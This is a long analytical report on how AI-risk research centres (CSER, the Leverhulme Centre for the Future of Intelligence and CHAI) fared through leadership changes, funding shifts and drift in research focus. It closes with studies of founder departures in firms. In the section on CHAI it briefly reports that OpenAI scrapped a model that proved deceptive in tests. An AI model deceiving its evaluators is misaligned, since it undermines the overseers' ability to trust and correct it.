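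The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a multi-million-dollar endowment from Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur, that will pay for a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk within CSER. The university invests the endowment and spends the income, so the post can outlast any single grant. Rees called the donation "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University".

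Feinberg came to the center through his friendship with Rees, and he asked for Rees's name to be in the title. He began discussing the gift with Rees and Connelly, and the discussions continued under Amadae. In *Spotlight on cultivation*, the University of Cambridge's fundraising office credits both directors and praises the transition between them. The office has an interest in describing its own work favorably, but the gift went ahead despite the change of director, which is good evidence that Connelly left on decent terms.

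The gift also shows that a center can benefit from a founder who doesn't run it. Rees was in his eighties and had never managed CSER day to day, yet his friendship with one donor brought in perhaps the longest-lasting funding in its history. At FHI the best-known person was also the director, so a problem with one role became a problem with the other. A scandal or illness involving Rees would have hurt CSER's fundraising, but someone else would still have been there to approve leave and deal with the university.

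The chair is one post in a center that had nine research associates and senior research associates at the end of Connelly's term, and the other posts still need grants. Cambridge did not name a holder when it described the gift, and it has not said whether the professor will also be the director. Combining the two jobs would solve the recruiting problem that GPI and CSER both had. Amadae called the gift a "springboard" and hoped that other donors would match it, so she evidently did not regard the center's future as secure.

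### Dealings with Cambridge

CSER has had no well-documented public controversy comparable to Bostrom's email or FHI's quarrel with its faculty. This is limited evidence of good relations with the university, since outsiders knew little about FHI's troubles until it closed. However, CSER kept hiring in 2020, appointed two directors from outside Cambridge, started a degree and received an endowed chair, all of which would have required the university's cooperation.

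In 2020 CSER published a report on whether Cambridge University, which held assets of about £3.5 billion, should sell its investments in fossil fuels. Members of the university disagreed strongly on the question. The report drew on academic research, the university's own records, and interviews and focus groups with people inside and outside the institution. Its researchers set out the moral, political and financial arguments on each side and estimated the cost of several options.

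CSER handled the subject sensibly by giving Cambridge a report it could use in making a decision. A center on fixed-term money could easily have avoided the subject, or joined the campaign and annoyed the people who manage the endowment. But one report is not enough to explain why the relationship held up, and Cambridge had plenty of other reasons to value a center associated with Rees.

### How much of the work is on AI?

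Concern about the danger of AI first brought Price and Tallinn together, and the center once played a prominent part in making that danger a respectable subject. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, it helped organize a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting research on safe AI, which thousands of research leaders signed. By 2026 its director was in the news for a course on nuclear weapons, which on the surface looks like a drift away from AI.

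That is less obvious from the figures for 2016. Of the seven researchers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh listed besides Price and himself, only Liu worked mainly on AI. The others studied subjects such as biological risk, disaster law, population ethics and ways of spotting new threats early. Two of the center's ten research priorities were about AI. Of the six priorities it planned to add the next year, three concerned AI safety, AI policy and autonomous weapons, and a fourth possible one was AI and cybersecurity.

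But much of that work was going to happen at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER had just spun off and which Ó hÉigeartaigh called "one major side project". The new center was about to recruit five postdoctoral researchers at Cambridge for AI safety, policy and philosophy, while CSER had already committed its own grants. CSER's leaders had in effect decided to put most of Cambridge's AI posts in the new center and keep CSER broad.

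AI nevertheless took up far more of CSER's work by 2020. It was formally one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment and the management of extreme technological risks. CSER's *Report Jan June 2020* (2020) covers seven peer-reviewed papers, four of them about AI, including one on whether a central body should govern it. The center summarized eight journal articles for May to September, and another four of these were on AI. Three of the six researchers who joined in those months, Burden, Matthijs Maas and Jess Whittlestone, also had projects on AI.

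These proportions depend on short lists and a rough reading of titles and abstracts. In the four months to February 2020, the center published six peer-reviewed papers, of which only one was about AI and another was a mathematical model of the decline of the Western Roman Empire. The proportions also leave out work other than papers. Avin had run more than a dozen exercises in which participants, some from leading AI companies, acted out possible futures for the technology. In January 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues held a workshop at a major AI conference that featured over 20 papers on AI safety.

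Most of the AI specialists had left by the end of Connelly's term. Burden, Maas, Whittlestone and Liu were all listed as former staff. Of the nine remaining research associates and senior research associates, only Avin had a clear record of working mainly on AI. Haydn Belfield, the academic project manager, had also written advice to governments on AI. Job titles can hide changes in what people study, but the fall in the number of AI specialists since 2020 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

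Some of them continued the same work elsewhere. Whittlestone became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which presented the move as a way to get AI the attention it deserved in senior policy circles (CLTR). Ó hÉigeartaigh had been expected to stay at CSER after Connelly arrived, but within about eighteen months he too was listed among former staff, as the head of a separate Cambridge program, according to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*. Several outside AI researchers, including Hernández-Orallo and GovAI's founder Allan Dafoe, were still affiliates of the center, though affiliates can range from close collaborators to people who are only listed on a website.

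There is less evidence about the center's work under Amadae. According to Bright Network, CSER looked for a part-time assistant in 2025 to work with her on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She was also finishing a book on "computational tyranny", her term for the way digital media increasingly envelop communication and social life. AI therefore still has a place in the center's program, at least through its director. She seems mainly interested in how AI affects politics and war, whereas Burden's 2020 project dealt with how to evaluate the capabilities of AI systems.

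Someone who cares mostly about AI risk could reasonably call this a loss of purpose. CSER had built up a group of AI researchers before most governments took the subject seriously, then let it shrink just as the subject became urgent. The two directors it appointed from outside were a historian and a political scientist with much wider interests, and Connelly left to take a job concerned with AI.

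The center seems to have been meant to cover a broad range of risks. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation while he was executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed nuclear war, climate change and the loss of species before biotechnology and AI. He said that different advisers had brought different concerns, with Rees particularly worried about engineered organisms, Dasgupta and the biologist William Sutherland about biodiversity, and Price, Tallinn and Russell about AI systems that people might be unable to control. He also said that AI at the time was not yet capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk.

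This breadth is partly a result of having several founders. Bostrom could turn FHI toward AI by following his own interests, but no one at CSER could do the same, and the people who most wanted to work on AI had a second center to go to. The share of AI specialists on the staff at the end of Connelly's term was also close to its 2016 level, so if any year was unusual, it was 2020.

CSER therefore counts as stable, since it is open and still studies the threats it was set up to study. The reservation about FHI's broad purposes applies here too. CSER is probably weaker in AI risk research than it was in 2020, and much of what it lost went to other groups, some of them in Cambridge.

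## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence after Huw Price

Price also led CSER's newer neighbor, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and his departure was uneventful. He gave up his posts one at a time, and his successor had been running the center day to day since 2016. Funding is a harder problem for the center than succession, because the ten-year grant that created it was due to run out around October 2026.

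### Price's gradual exit

The founders planned to appoint a second leader before hiring any researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that their first priority was to find an executive director, who would start the following October, and that research posts would most likely begin in April 2017.

They hired Cave, who had a PhD in philosophy from Cambridge and had worked for nearly a decade as a policy adviser and diplomat at the British Foreign Office, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave*. As executive director, he oversaw a team of researchers across five programs, according to an XPRIZE profile from those years, *Stephen Cave*. His background in philosophy and diplomacy suited him to a job that partly involved dealing with a university on other people's behalf.

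Price retired from his Cambridge chair in 2020. The university appoints its established academics up to a retiring age, so everyone involved could probably anticipate his retirement. That January, *Bird from KCL to Cambridge*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, named his successor in the chair and reported that Price would stay at the center half-time, with no formal teaching duties, through 2026.

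Price left the top post much sooner than that. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says his time as academic director ended in October 2021, and he still chairs its strategy group. There is no public explanation for the timing and no sign of a quarrel. Cave, who had five years' experience of the center, took over as director, and Price was still available for advice. GovAI's handover to Garfinkel that same year had the same advantages.

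At the end of 2019, the Leverhulme Centre scores one point out of five for founder dependence, because Price had been its only academic director. It gets no point for dealings with Cambridge because of Cave's position. The Leverhulme Trust chose the center in a competition, based on a proposal that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop, and no evidence suggests that Price's leadership was a leading reason for the award. The research was spread over many projects with their own leaders, and the press paid more attention to Hawking than to Price. CSER's stricter score is also one, which is unsurprising because the two centers shared a founder and divided the top job in the same way.

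After 2021 the center arguably depended more on Cave than it had on Price. In November 2025 it still listed a single director and no executive director, although several associate directors shared the work. Cave had also been running a new institute since 2023, so if he had left suddenly, Cambridge would have had to fill two posts at once.

Rachel Adams's appointment as executive director reduced this risk. She took up the post between November 2025 and March 19, 2026. By the latter date, the Institute for Technology and Humanity had posted an undated announcement saying she was starting that week. Adams is the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fairer ways of using and governing AI. Her remark that she was joining "in this new capacity" suggests she already had some connection with the Cambridge center. Cave stayed on as academic director, so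 the center once again had two leaders.

### What the £10 million paid for

The center received its grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a general academic funder. The other three grants in the same round went to research on forensic science at Dundee, new materials at Liverpool and climate change at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016).

Most of the grant seems to have been spent on researchers. The 2015 plan was for about ten postdoctoral posts at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, Berkeley and elsewhere. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* later described ten projects, most of which employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. The grant averaged £1 million a year, or about £90,000 each for ten researchers and an executive director. That money also had to cover events, travel and support staff, so it probably did not pay for much else.

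The universities largely paid for the senior academics themselves. According to the University of Glasgow, a university applying to the same scheme now covers most of a director's time and can expect no money to replace the teaching of researchers without a leadership role. Glasgow also suggests that a host offer roughly one studentship for every £1 million of the grant. The terms may have been different in 2015. If they were similar, Cambridge had to commit its own resources from the start, and Price's retirement from his chair would have cost the grant little or nothing.

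Neither the trust nor the center appears to have published an exact end date for the grant. Ten years from the October 2016 launch would be October 2026, which is consistent with the plan to keep Price half-time through 2026. But the grant could run into 2027 if the ten years began with the first research posts, or if the trust let the center spend leftover money late.

There is no public sign of a renewal, and a second grant of the same kind looks unlikely soon. The trust's next competition for research centers opens in February 2027, with outline bids due in June, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, so even a successful bid would leave a gap. Bournemouth University notes that under the scheme's rules, new centers should not duplicate existing university centers of a comparable scale. A proposal to continue the Leverhulme Centre under another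 name would struggle to meet that rule.

No single donor has publicly replaced the trust. The center now relies on research grants and teaching, and its budget is not public. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, puts the annual spending of the institute that contains the center at about £6 million. The Leverhulme grant averaged a sixth of that per year, and some of the money went to other universities. Losing the grant would hurt the center but should not be enough to close the institute.

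The center's ability to survive without the grant has not yet been tested. In September 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed it as one of its three centers and had announced several new projects over the summer. But by December only about two months had passed since the money had probably run out, and contracts can outlast the grant that first paid for them. FHI stayed open for more than three years after its hiring freeze. A better test would be whether the Leverhulme Centre still has about as many research staff in 2028.

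### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on November 21, 2023. It brought together the Leverhulme Centre, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, the last of which develops AI systems as well as studying their effects. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* introduced Cave as the institute's director. By May 2026 he shared the job with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing who directs the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

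The institute belongs to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, alongside the Faculty of Philosophy and the other faculties. It has its own manager, who reports to the school's deputy secretary and leads a team responsible for recruitment, budgets and grants, whereas FHI relied on its faculty's small office. The school had 700 staff and an annual budget of more than £45 million in early 2025, so the institute's three research centers are much less likely to outgrow it.

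This arrangement avoids several of FHI's problems, though perhaps not deliberately. The administrators work for the centers but also belong to the university, so nobody has to represent the centers unofficially to a reluctant faculty. Cambridge's vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, publicly welcomed the institute at its launch. The manager's post, which the university advertised in June 2026, is permanent. Cambridge probably would not have offered a permanent post if it expected to close the institute when the Leverhulme money ran out.

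A larger institute puts the individual centers at risk because it makes them easier to merge. If money ran short, Cambridge could combine two of them and keep the institute's name. All three have kept their names and programs so far.

### Turning students into permanent posts

CSER is counting on a new master's degree to secure its future. The Leverhulme Centre started teaching earlier and has launched two degrees. Its Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society, which it runs with Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, was Britain's first master's degree in the ethics of AI. In November 2023 the course was entering its fourth year. Its students included senior people from most of the major technology companies, as well as lawyers, journalists, artists and National Health Service staff. The center had just launched its second degree, the MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms.

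At first the center staffed these courses much as it staffed research, with temporary contracts. The University of Cambridge's advertisement *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)*, with applications due in September 2024, offered an initial 12 months to someone who would mainly teach on the older degree. Another Cambridge advertisement, *Assistant Professorship in the policy or law of AI, data and algorithms*, sought someone to co-lead the MPhil in its second year. That post was also fixed-term, even though the work would clearly continue as long as the degree did.

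The center began to offer permanent jobs in December 2024, when it advertised the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024). According to the university's fuller job description, *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*, the opening "reflects student demand for tuition and supervision". The successful candidate would serve five years' probation and could then stay until retirement age. A companion post, which the university advertised as *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*, was also permanent.

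A popular degree can justify permanent posts because its fees and teaching continue regardless of the center's research grants. The new assistant professors can also spend part of their time on research, so the fees indirectly support that work.

By October 2025 the center had filled both posts, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Lucius Caviola took the one in social science and Dorian Peters the one in ethical design. Peters had been an associate director of the center since at least 2023, so the appointment also gave one of its existing leaders a permanent post. In July 2025 the University of Cambridge had advertised another permanent post, *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025), which the center would share with the Department of Engineering. It is unclear whether anyone has filled it.

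Teaching has given only a minority of the staff secure jobs. In May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* listed 20 people at the Leverhulme Centre. Five were assistant, associate or teaching professors with responsibilities for its courses, though these posts may not all be permanent. Ten had research titles of the kind that usually depend on grants, including a Future Leaders Fellow funded by UKRI, the British government's research funding agency. The other five were directors of the center or its programs. If research grants ended, the center could probably keep running its degrees but would lose many of its researchers.

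The university has not applied the same approach everywhere in the institute. The Centre for Human Inspired Artificial Intelligence's *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)* advertised two temporary jobs leading a new PhD and MPhil. Cambridge may want to see whether students come before it offers permanent jobs, which is also how it handled the director's job at CSER. By July 2026, the institute offered four master's degrees and a PhD, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. These programmes will compete with one another for some of the same applicants, and a few years of poor recruitment would make further permanent posts hard to justify.

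### From long-term AI to AI ethics

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2015 announcement put the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI" at the core of the new center's work. The center would have a broader scope than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk, including some nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. The Leverhulme Trust also expected a new field of research on AI's long-term impacts.

The center now describes its work differently. The December 2024 advertisement says it has "pioneered research into the ethics of AI since 2016". In September 2026 the institute described the center's subject as the nature, ethics and impact of AI, with no mention of the long term. The permanent posts the center has filled are in social science and ethical design, and the advertisement for the first did not require knowledge of specific AI systems. If long-term safety had remained central to its work,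 the center would probably have created at least one of its first permanent posts in that subject.

But the older agenda survives. After leaving CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh continued his work at the Leverhulme Centre, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists him as an associate director and program director there. AI safety is one of the possible research areas for the post shared with Engineering. Mapping the Arts and Humanities reports that the center's current research also addresses the growing cognitive capabilities of large language models. In 2015 this would have sounded like long-term research, because machines with such abilities were still hypothetical.

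On balance, the center has drifted mildly. Its emphasis on ethics has lasted at least two years, and long-term AI has gone from being its core to one interest among several. Someone who gives more weight to the breadth of the original plan could reasonably call the center stable.

The partnership has also become smaller. FHI and its parent, the Oxford Martin School, were among the founding partners, and Bostrom expected the Leverhulme money to help FHI "significantly further scale up" its research, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). By early 2025 the center named only Imperial and Berkeley as partners. FHI's closure in 2024 is the obvious explanation, although the center could presumably have found another Oxford partner if it had badly wanted one. Some of the work at Imperial was far from the founding plan.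 In 2023 Peters spent two days a week there helping engineers apply the center's ideas, with a particular interest in users' wellbeing.

Price's departure explains little of the drift. His account of the center, from before he retired, already gives as much space to fairness, democracy and the stories people tell about AI as to aligning machines with human values. Work on the first ethics degree must have begun while he was still academic director. Cave may have had more influence, since he works on the ethics of technology and co-edited a 2020 book on AI narratives. But he had been at the center from the beginning, so his influence did not depend on Price's leaving.

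Changes in AI are a better explanation. When the center opened, its founders were preparing for machines that might arrive later in the century. By the time the institute opened, ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within sixty days of launching, and governments were writing laws for systems already in use. A center that wanted to influence policy had good reason to study those systems. Some of the apparent drift occurred because the center's original subject arrived sooner than expected.

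This does not fully explain the emphasis on ethics, because the same advances also made research on AI safety more urgent. Teaching probably accounts for much of the rest. The center's students include lawyers, journalists and employees of companies and public services, and many want help with AI systems they already have to deal with. Their demand justified the new permanent posts, so these went to people who could teach about such systems. The degrees that make the center less dependent on grants may therefore also keep it further from its founding purpose, whoever directs it.

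## The Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell

Russell has led CHAI since it opened in 2016 and was still its director in late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). The other three main centers have each had to work without their founding director, either because he retired or because his university suspended him. CHAI has not, and no plan for Russell's successor appears to be public.

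CHAI depends on Russell almost as much as FHI depended on Bostrom. But it has had an executive director for almost all of its existence, its professors run their own laboratories, and it is part of a large computer science department where AI is a standard research subject. These advantages probably explain much of its quiet first decade. It is much harder to say whether they would be enough without Russell.

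### Two leaders with several jobs each

Russell is CHAI's faculty director, a title that corresponds to academic director at the Cambridge centers. Mark Nitzberg has been executive director since February 2017 and oversees operations and strategic direction, according to The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*. He holds a Harvard doctorate in computer vision and has built several technology companies. He also heads strategic outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab, the larger group to which CHAI belongs, so his standing at the university doesn't depend only on Russell.

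Russell supervises research and speaks for the center in public, and the public work takes a great deal of time. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), he gave hundreds of talks and interviews in the year to April 2023. On April 14, 2023 alone, he met the staff of three US senators. The report also calls him instrumental in getting recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. This is the center's own assessment of its director, so it deserves some caution.

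During these months, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers, four students completed doctorates, and the center added three postdoctoral researchers. Somebody other than Russell was evidently handling much of the daily work. Still, a retired director usually can't approve an appointment or call a donor the way a traveling director can.

Nitzberg is also a limited safeguard because he and Russell run a second organization together, and a crisis there could occupy both of CHAI's leaders at once. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI began in 2024, with Russell as president pro tempore and Nitzberg as interim executive director. Both still held these nominally temporary posts when the association presented its priorities for 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*.

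If Russell left suddenly, Nitzberg could presumably keep the center running for a while. But he is a staff member, not a professor, and the University of California normally puts a tenured professor in charge of its formal research units. Even if CHAI is not such a unit, its donors and doctoral students would probably expect a senior academic to be responsible for the research.

Russell has no obvious departure date to plan for, because American universities, unlike Cambridge, generally cannot impose a retirement age on tenured professors. He has been at Berkeley for 40 years and could stay for many more, which makes it easy to put off the question of succession.

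### Open Philanthropy's grants

Before CHAI opened, Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources for his and his students' research, according to Open Philanthropy. The largest part was $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, presumably Berkeley's share of the grant for the Cambridge-led center. The rest came from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantially more. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it in the near future.

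Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers. The launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed other funding to reach that level of spending. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied, because it more than doubled its support in 2021.

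Its main grants for CHAI went either to the university or to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an outside charity that supports the center's work.

| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of CHAI |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 over two years | Research by students and postdocs |
| After January 2019 | BERI | $705,000 over two years | Machine-learning researchers and other support |
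| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 over five years | Renewal of the launch grant |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 over two years | Interns |

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and its 2021 counterpart give the dates of the second and fourth grants. Open Philanthropy describes the first grant to BERI, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of the second. The five grants total about $19.5 million, excluding several earlier awards to BERI.

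The renewal averaged $2.4 million a year. Russell estimated in 2016 that CHAI could eventually spend about $7 million a year with full funding. Unless other donors made up the difference, CHAI has stayed well below that size.

Because BERI is a separate charity, it can hire people and pay stipends without going through the university's grants office. It has hired machine-learning researchers to work with CHAI, and it employs Russell's executive assistant. Open Philanthropy was already funding BERI in 2017, when CHAI was a year old and had no known dispute with the university. FHI's leaders set up a foundation for similar purposes only in 2020, the year the hiring freeze began.

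CHAI's current funding is unclear. Open Philanthropy's five-year renewal, made in January 2021, ended around the start of 2026, or in August 2026 if it began only when the launch grant finished. Open Philanthropy revised the amount in April 2024, but there is no clear public sign of a second renewal. CHAI may be spending the rest of the grant, or it may have unannounced new gifts. In December 2025 it still named Open Philanthropy as a sponsor, along with the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. The Leverhulme money should also have run out by about now.

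In 2016 Russell applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a further $7 million to $10 million over ten years. CHAI does not list the NSF as a sponsor, so the application probably failed. The NSF did fund a workshop in October 2022, at which 51 people from several disciplines discussed how to build provably safe AI systems. This was the center's first government-funded workshop, six years after it opened. CHAI belongs in the aligned-funder class, and it has had little success, or perhaps little interest, in becoming less dependent on such donors.

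### How much depends on Russell

At the end of 2019, CHAI scores three out of five for founder dependence, or four if a doubtful point for funding is counted, compared with FHI's four. Russell had always held the top post. The funding point is doubtful because Open Philanthropy made the launch grant mainly to build up AI safety as an academic field, with Russell's focus and reputation as a further consideration. Its published reasons for the 2021 renewal concerned research and student training, not Russell.

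CHAI exists to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems, which people can prove will work safely across a wide range of situations. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues for much the same program under nearly the same name. One of the center's main topics is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person without knowing in advance exactly what that person wants. Of the seven research fellows listed on CHAI's *Our People* page in September 2026, five worked with Russell or had him as a supervisor or mentor.

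Most of the evidence that Russell was CHAI's public name dates from after 2019, but the press is unlikely to have known the center by anyone else's name earlier. The 2023 report lists more than 30 interviews and articles involving Russell, and the list is only a selection. Journalists still seek him out. After OpenAI scrapped a model that had proved deceptive in tests, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quoted his reaction: "I think it's about time."

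CHAI does not get the point for dealings with its host university, because it has Nitzberg. FHI did get the point, and not having anyone like Nitzberg did it serious harm at Oxford. Russell would also have been better placed than Bostrom to repair relations with a host, since he once chaired Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and knows how it works.

### Professors with their own laboratories

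CHAI lists ten faculty members, including Russell, and about half work at other universities. Computer science professors typically run their own labs with separate students and grants, so losing CHAI's funding would not end all the work associated with it. Open Philanthropy, for example, made a separate grant to the InterACT Lab of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original members, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, is not a professor but also leads work on recommender systems with his own research engineer.

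Doctoral students make the center more resilient too. A university department admits them and awards their degrees, and they can often support themselves through fellowships, teaching or an adviser's other grants. If CHAI closed, most could probably finish their degrees under the same professors. FHI's researchers were mostly on short contracts and had no such protection. Postdoctoral researchers and staff at CHAI are less secure than the students because they usually depend on particular grants.

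Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's leading professors, already spends much of her time elsewhere. Around the start of 2024, after eight years on the Berkeley faculty, she announced in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, that she was taking leave to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said AI's growing capabilities had convinced her to do alignment work in industry as well. TechCrunch reported that she would split her time between the company and Berkeley, but her biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, describes her only as on leave. In July 2026, *Anca Dragan*, a profile from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, still listed both posts.

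The effect of Dragan's move on CHAI is hard to measure. The 2023 report lists nine conference papers under CHAI's graduate students, and names Dragan as an author of four and Russell of two. These counts are a rough guide at best, since the report shortens some author lists and all four of Dragan's papers were with the same student, Micah Carroll. But they suggest that she did a lot of supervision that somebody else would now have to do. There is no public sign that a CHAI program closed because of her move.

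Her departure also left fewer possible successors. Besides Russell, the Berkeley professors in the 2016 plan were Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths. Griffiths has since moved to Princeton, which leaves Abbeel, a specialist in robotics and machine learning. Two more recent Berkeley members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work largely on health, inequality and social science. Any of the three might make a good director, but none has a research agenda as close to the center's as Russell's.

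CHAI's website doesn't reliably show how active its members are. It still lists Dragan without mentioning DeepMind, and the entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo says she will move to Princeton in July 2018. Some of the ten professors may now have little to do with the center.

Other departures are what a training center should hope for. Dragan's former students include professors at MIT and Princeton, and some lead their own alignment groups. Adam Gleave, who completed his doctorate at CHAI in 2023, founded FAR.AI. These careers spread CHAI's ideas well beyond Berkeley but don't provide the center with a new director.

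### Sharing the Kavli Center

Russell has shared the directorship of another Berkeley center, the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. It trains scientists to think about the ethical consequences of their work, initially in neuroscience, genetics and AI. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Has Been Selected As Inaugural Director of Kavli Center* (2021) announced his appointment that December, and the center began work the following month under Berkeley's vice chancellor for research.

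Russell was never the Kavli center's only prominent figure. FENS's *The Kavli Foundation launches two Kavli Centers* lists six other people who led it from the start, including the Nobel laureates Jennifer Doudna and Saul Perlmutter. Another was Jodi Halpern, a Berkeley bioethics professor who co-founded the center and later became its co-director. The Kavli Foundation's undated *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director* quotes Russell saying she was central to the success of the center's fellowship program.

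The center has stayed active. In *Science and Society* (2025), Sophia Tomatz and Ilina Bhaya-Grossman describe meeting there for a couple of hours each week with about ten other Berkeley researchers to discuss questions such as how to regulate AI.

The arrangement at the Kavli Center is decent evidence that Russell can work with an equal, which no one has shown of Bostrom at FHI. It is weaker evidence that he would share authority at CHAI. The Kavli Center covers several sciences, so it had an obvious need for a leader from outside computer science, and the foundation that funds it may have encouraged the change. Russell also had less of his own work at stake there than at CHAI, where a co-director with equal authority could change a research program he has spent years building.

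If Russell left both centers now, CHAI would have to find a professor to run it, while the Kavli Center would already have one. Appointing a co-director at CHAI would be an easy precaution if a suitable professor wanted the job.

### What Russell's retirement would test

Russell's retirement would first test whether CHAI's donors support the center or mainly him. The grants so far don't show which, because all of them went to a center he led. His successor would be less famous and would have to raise money, possibly after the center had spent the renewal grant.

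Russell's departure would also test whether Berkeley is willing to keep the center. The department has good reason to keep employing AI researchers, but it could do that without CHAI. A professor with a successful laboratory might see little benefit in taking over someone else's center and becoming responsible for its staff and donors. Recruiting a director from outside would be even harder, since a senior candidate would expect a permanent professorship. GPI and CSER both struggled to find a long-term director for much the same reason.

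CHAI could also survive Russell's departure but drift from its founding purpose. In late 2025 it still aimed to make AI provably beneficial, which is close to the value-alignment work it proposed in 2016, but Russell has been there throughout to defend that aim. Most leading AI systems are now large language models, which Russell's 2023 report describes as working on unknown principles. A new director might prefer to study and improve these models directly and leave proofs of safety to others. Even if that were a sensible decision, it could take CHAI away from its original aim.

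How Russell left would also matter. Price left his Cambridge posts gradually and remained available for advice. If Russell did the same, CHAI might appear independent of him while still relying on his name and contacts. A sudden illness or scandal would be a much harder test of its independence, and Nitzberg would have to deal with it before anyone had agreed on a successor.

CHAI's survival so far is therefore weak evidence about any of this. In 2015, when FHI was the same age, it was about to enter its period of fastest growth, and an observer would have had good reason to call it stable. Statisticians call a case like CHAI's "censored" because the center has lasted at least ten years but its eventual lifespan is unknown.

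CHAI counts as stable under the definition used for all the centers, because it is open and has kept its purpose. It is evidence that a center can depend heavily on one person and one main donor for ten years without serious trouble, as long as both stay. It is not an example of a center surviving the loss of its founder, and it does not prove that having a tenured founder in a large department makes succession safe.

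## What larger studies found when founders and leading scientists left

The AI-risk centers are too few to show how much a founder's departure usually matters, and CHAI still has its founder. Researchers have studied the question in much larger groups of magazines, start-ups and biomedical scientists. A founder's death usually does serious, lasting harm to a young company. After a leading scientist dies, close colleagues publish less, but newcomers to the field make up for the decline within about five years. The evidence on other departures is more mixed, and in some companies replacing the founder improved performance.

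None of these studies sampled university research centers, so their results apply to such centers only by analogy.

### Why resignations are poor evidence

Organizations that often change leaders tend to do badly, but this may be because they fire leaders after bad results. In an early study, *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness*, Grusky compared 16 professional baseball teams in 1921–41 and 1951–58 and found that teams with more frequent changes of manager did worse. Two critics reanalyzed Grusky's data and saw no visible change in performance after a new manager arrived, as Haveman and Khaire (2004) recount in *Survival beyond succession*.

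Start-up founders can also lose the job of chief executive because the firm is doing well. In a 2003 study of 202 internet firms, Noam Wasserman estimated that the rate at which founders gave up the post rose sharply when a firm finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside financing. He called this a paradox of success. In a later interview with Voyles, he said that 52% of the founder-chief executives in his data had lost the post by the third round of financing, and that nearly three-quarters of those had not stepped down voluntarily.

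Raising money is an odd measure of success, since a struggling firm may need more of it. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering* confirmed that firms with more financing rounds were less likely to have founders in executive posts, but found no such pattern for sales growth. Wasserman's 2003 results also concern why founders leave, so they don't show whether the firms did better or worse afterward.

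Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that replacing a founder appeared to improve the performance of companies with venture capital. Companies in their data that replaced a founder performed worse than those that did not, probably because investors had mostly replaced founders at companies already in trouble. To separate the effect of replacement from that of existing trouble, they used changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unconnected with any particular start-up. The improvement appeared when Ewens and Marx used only the replacements that the legal changes could explain.

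This method assumes that the legal changes affected start-ups only through the replacement of founders. That is debatable, because the changes could also have affected how start-ups hired engineers and salespeople. But the reversal is still a strong reason not to infer much from a founder's resignation.

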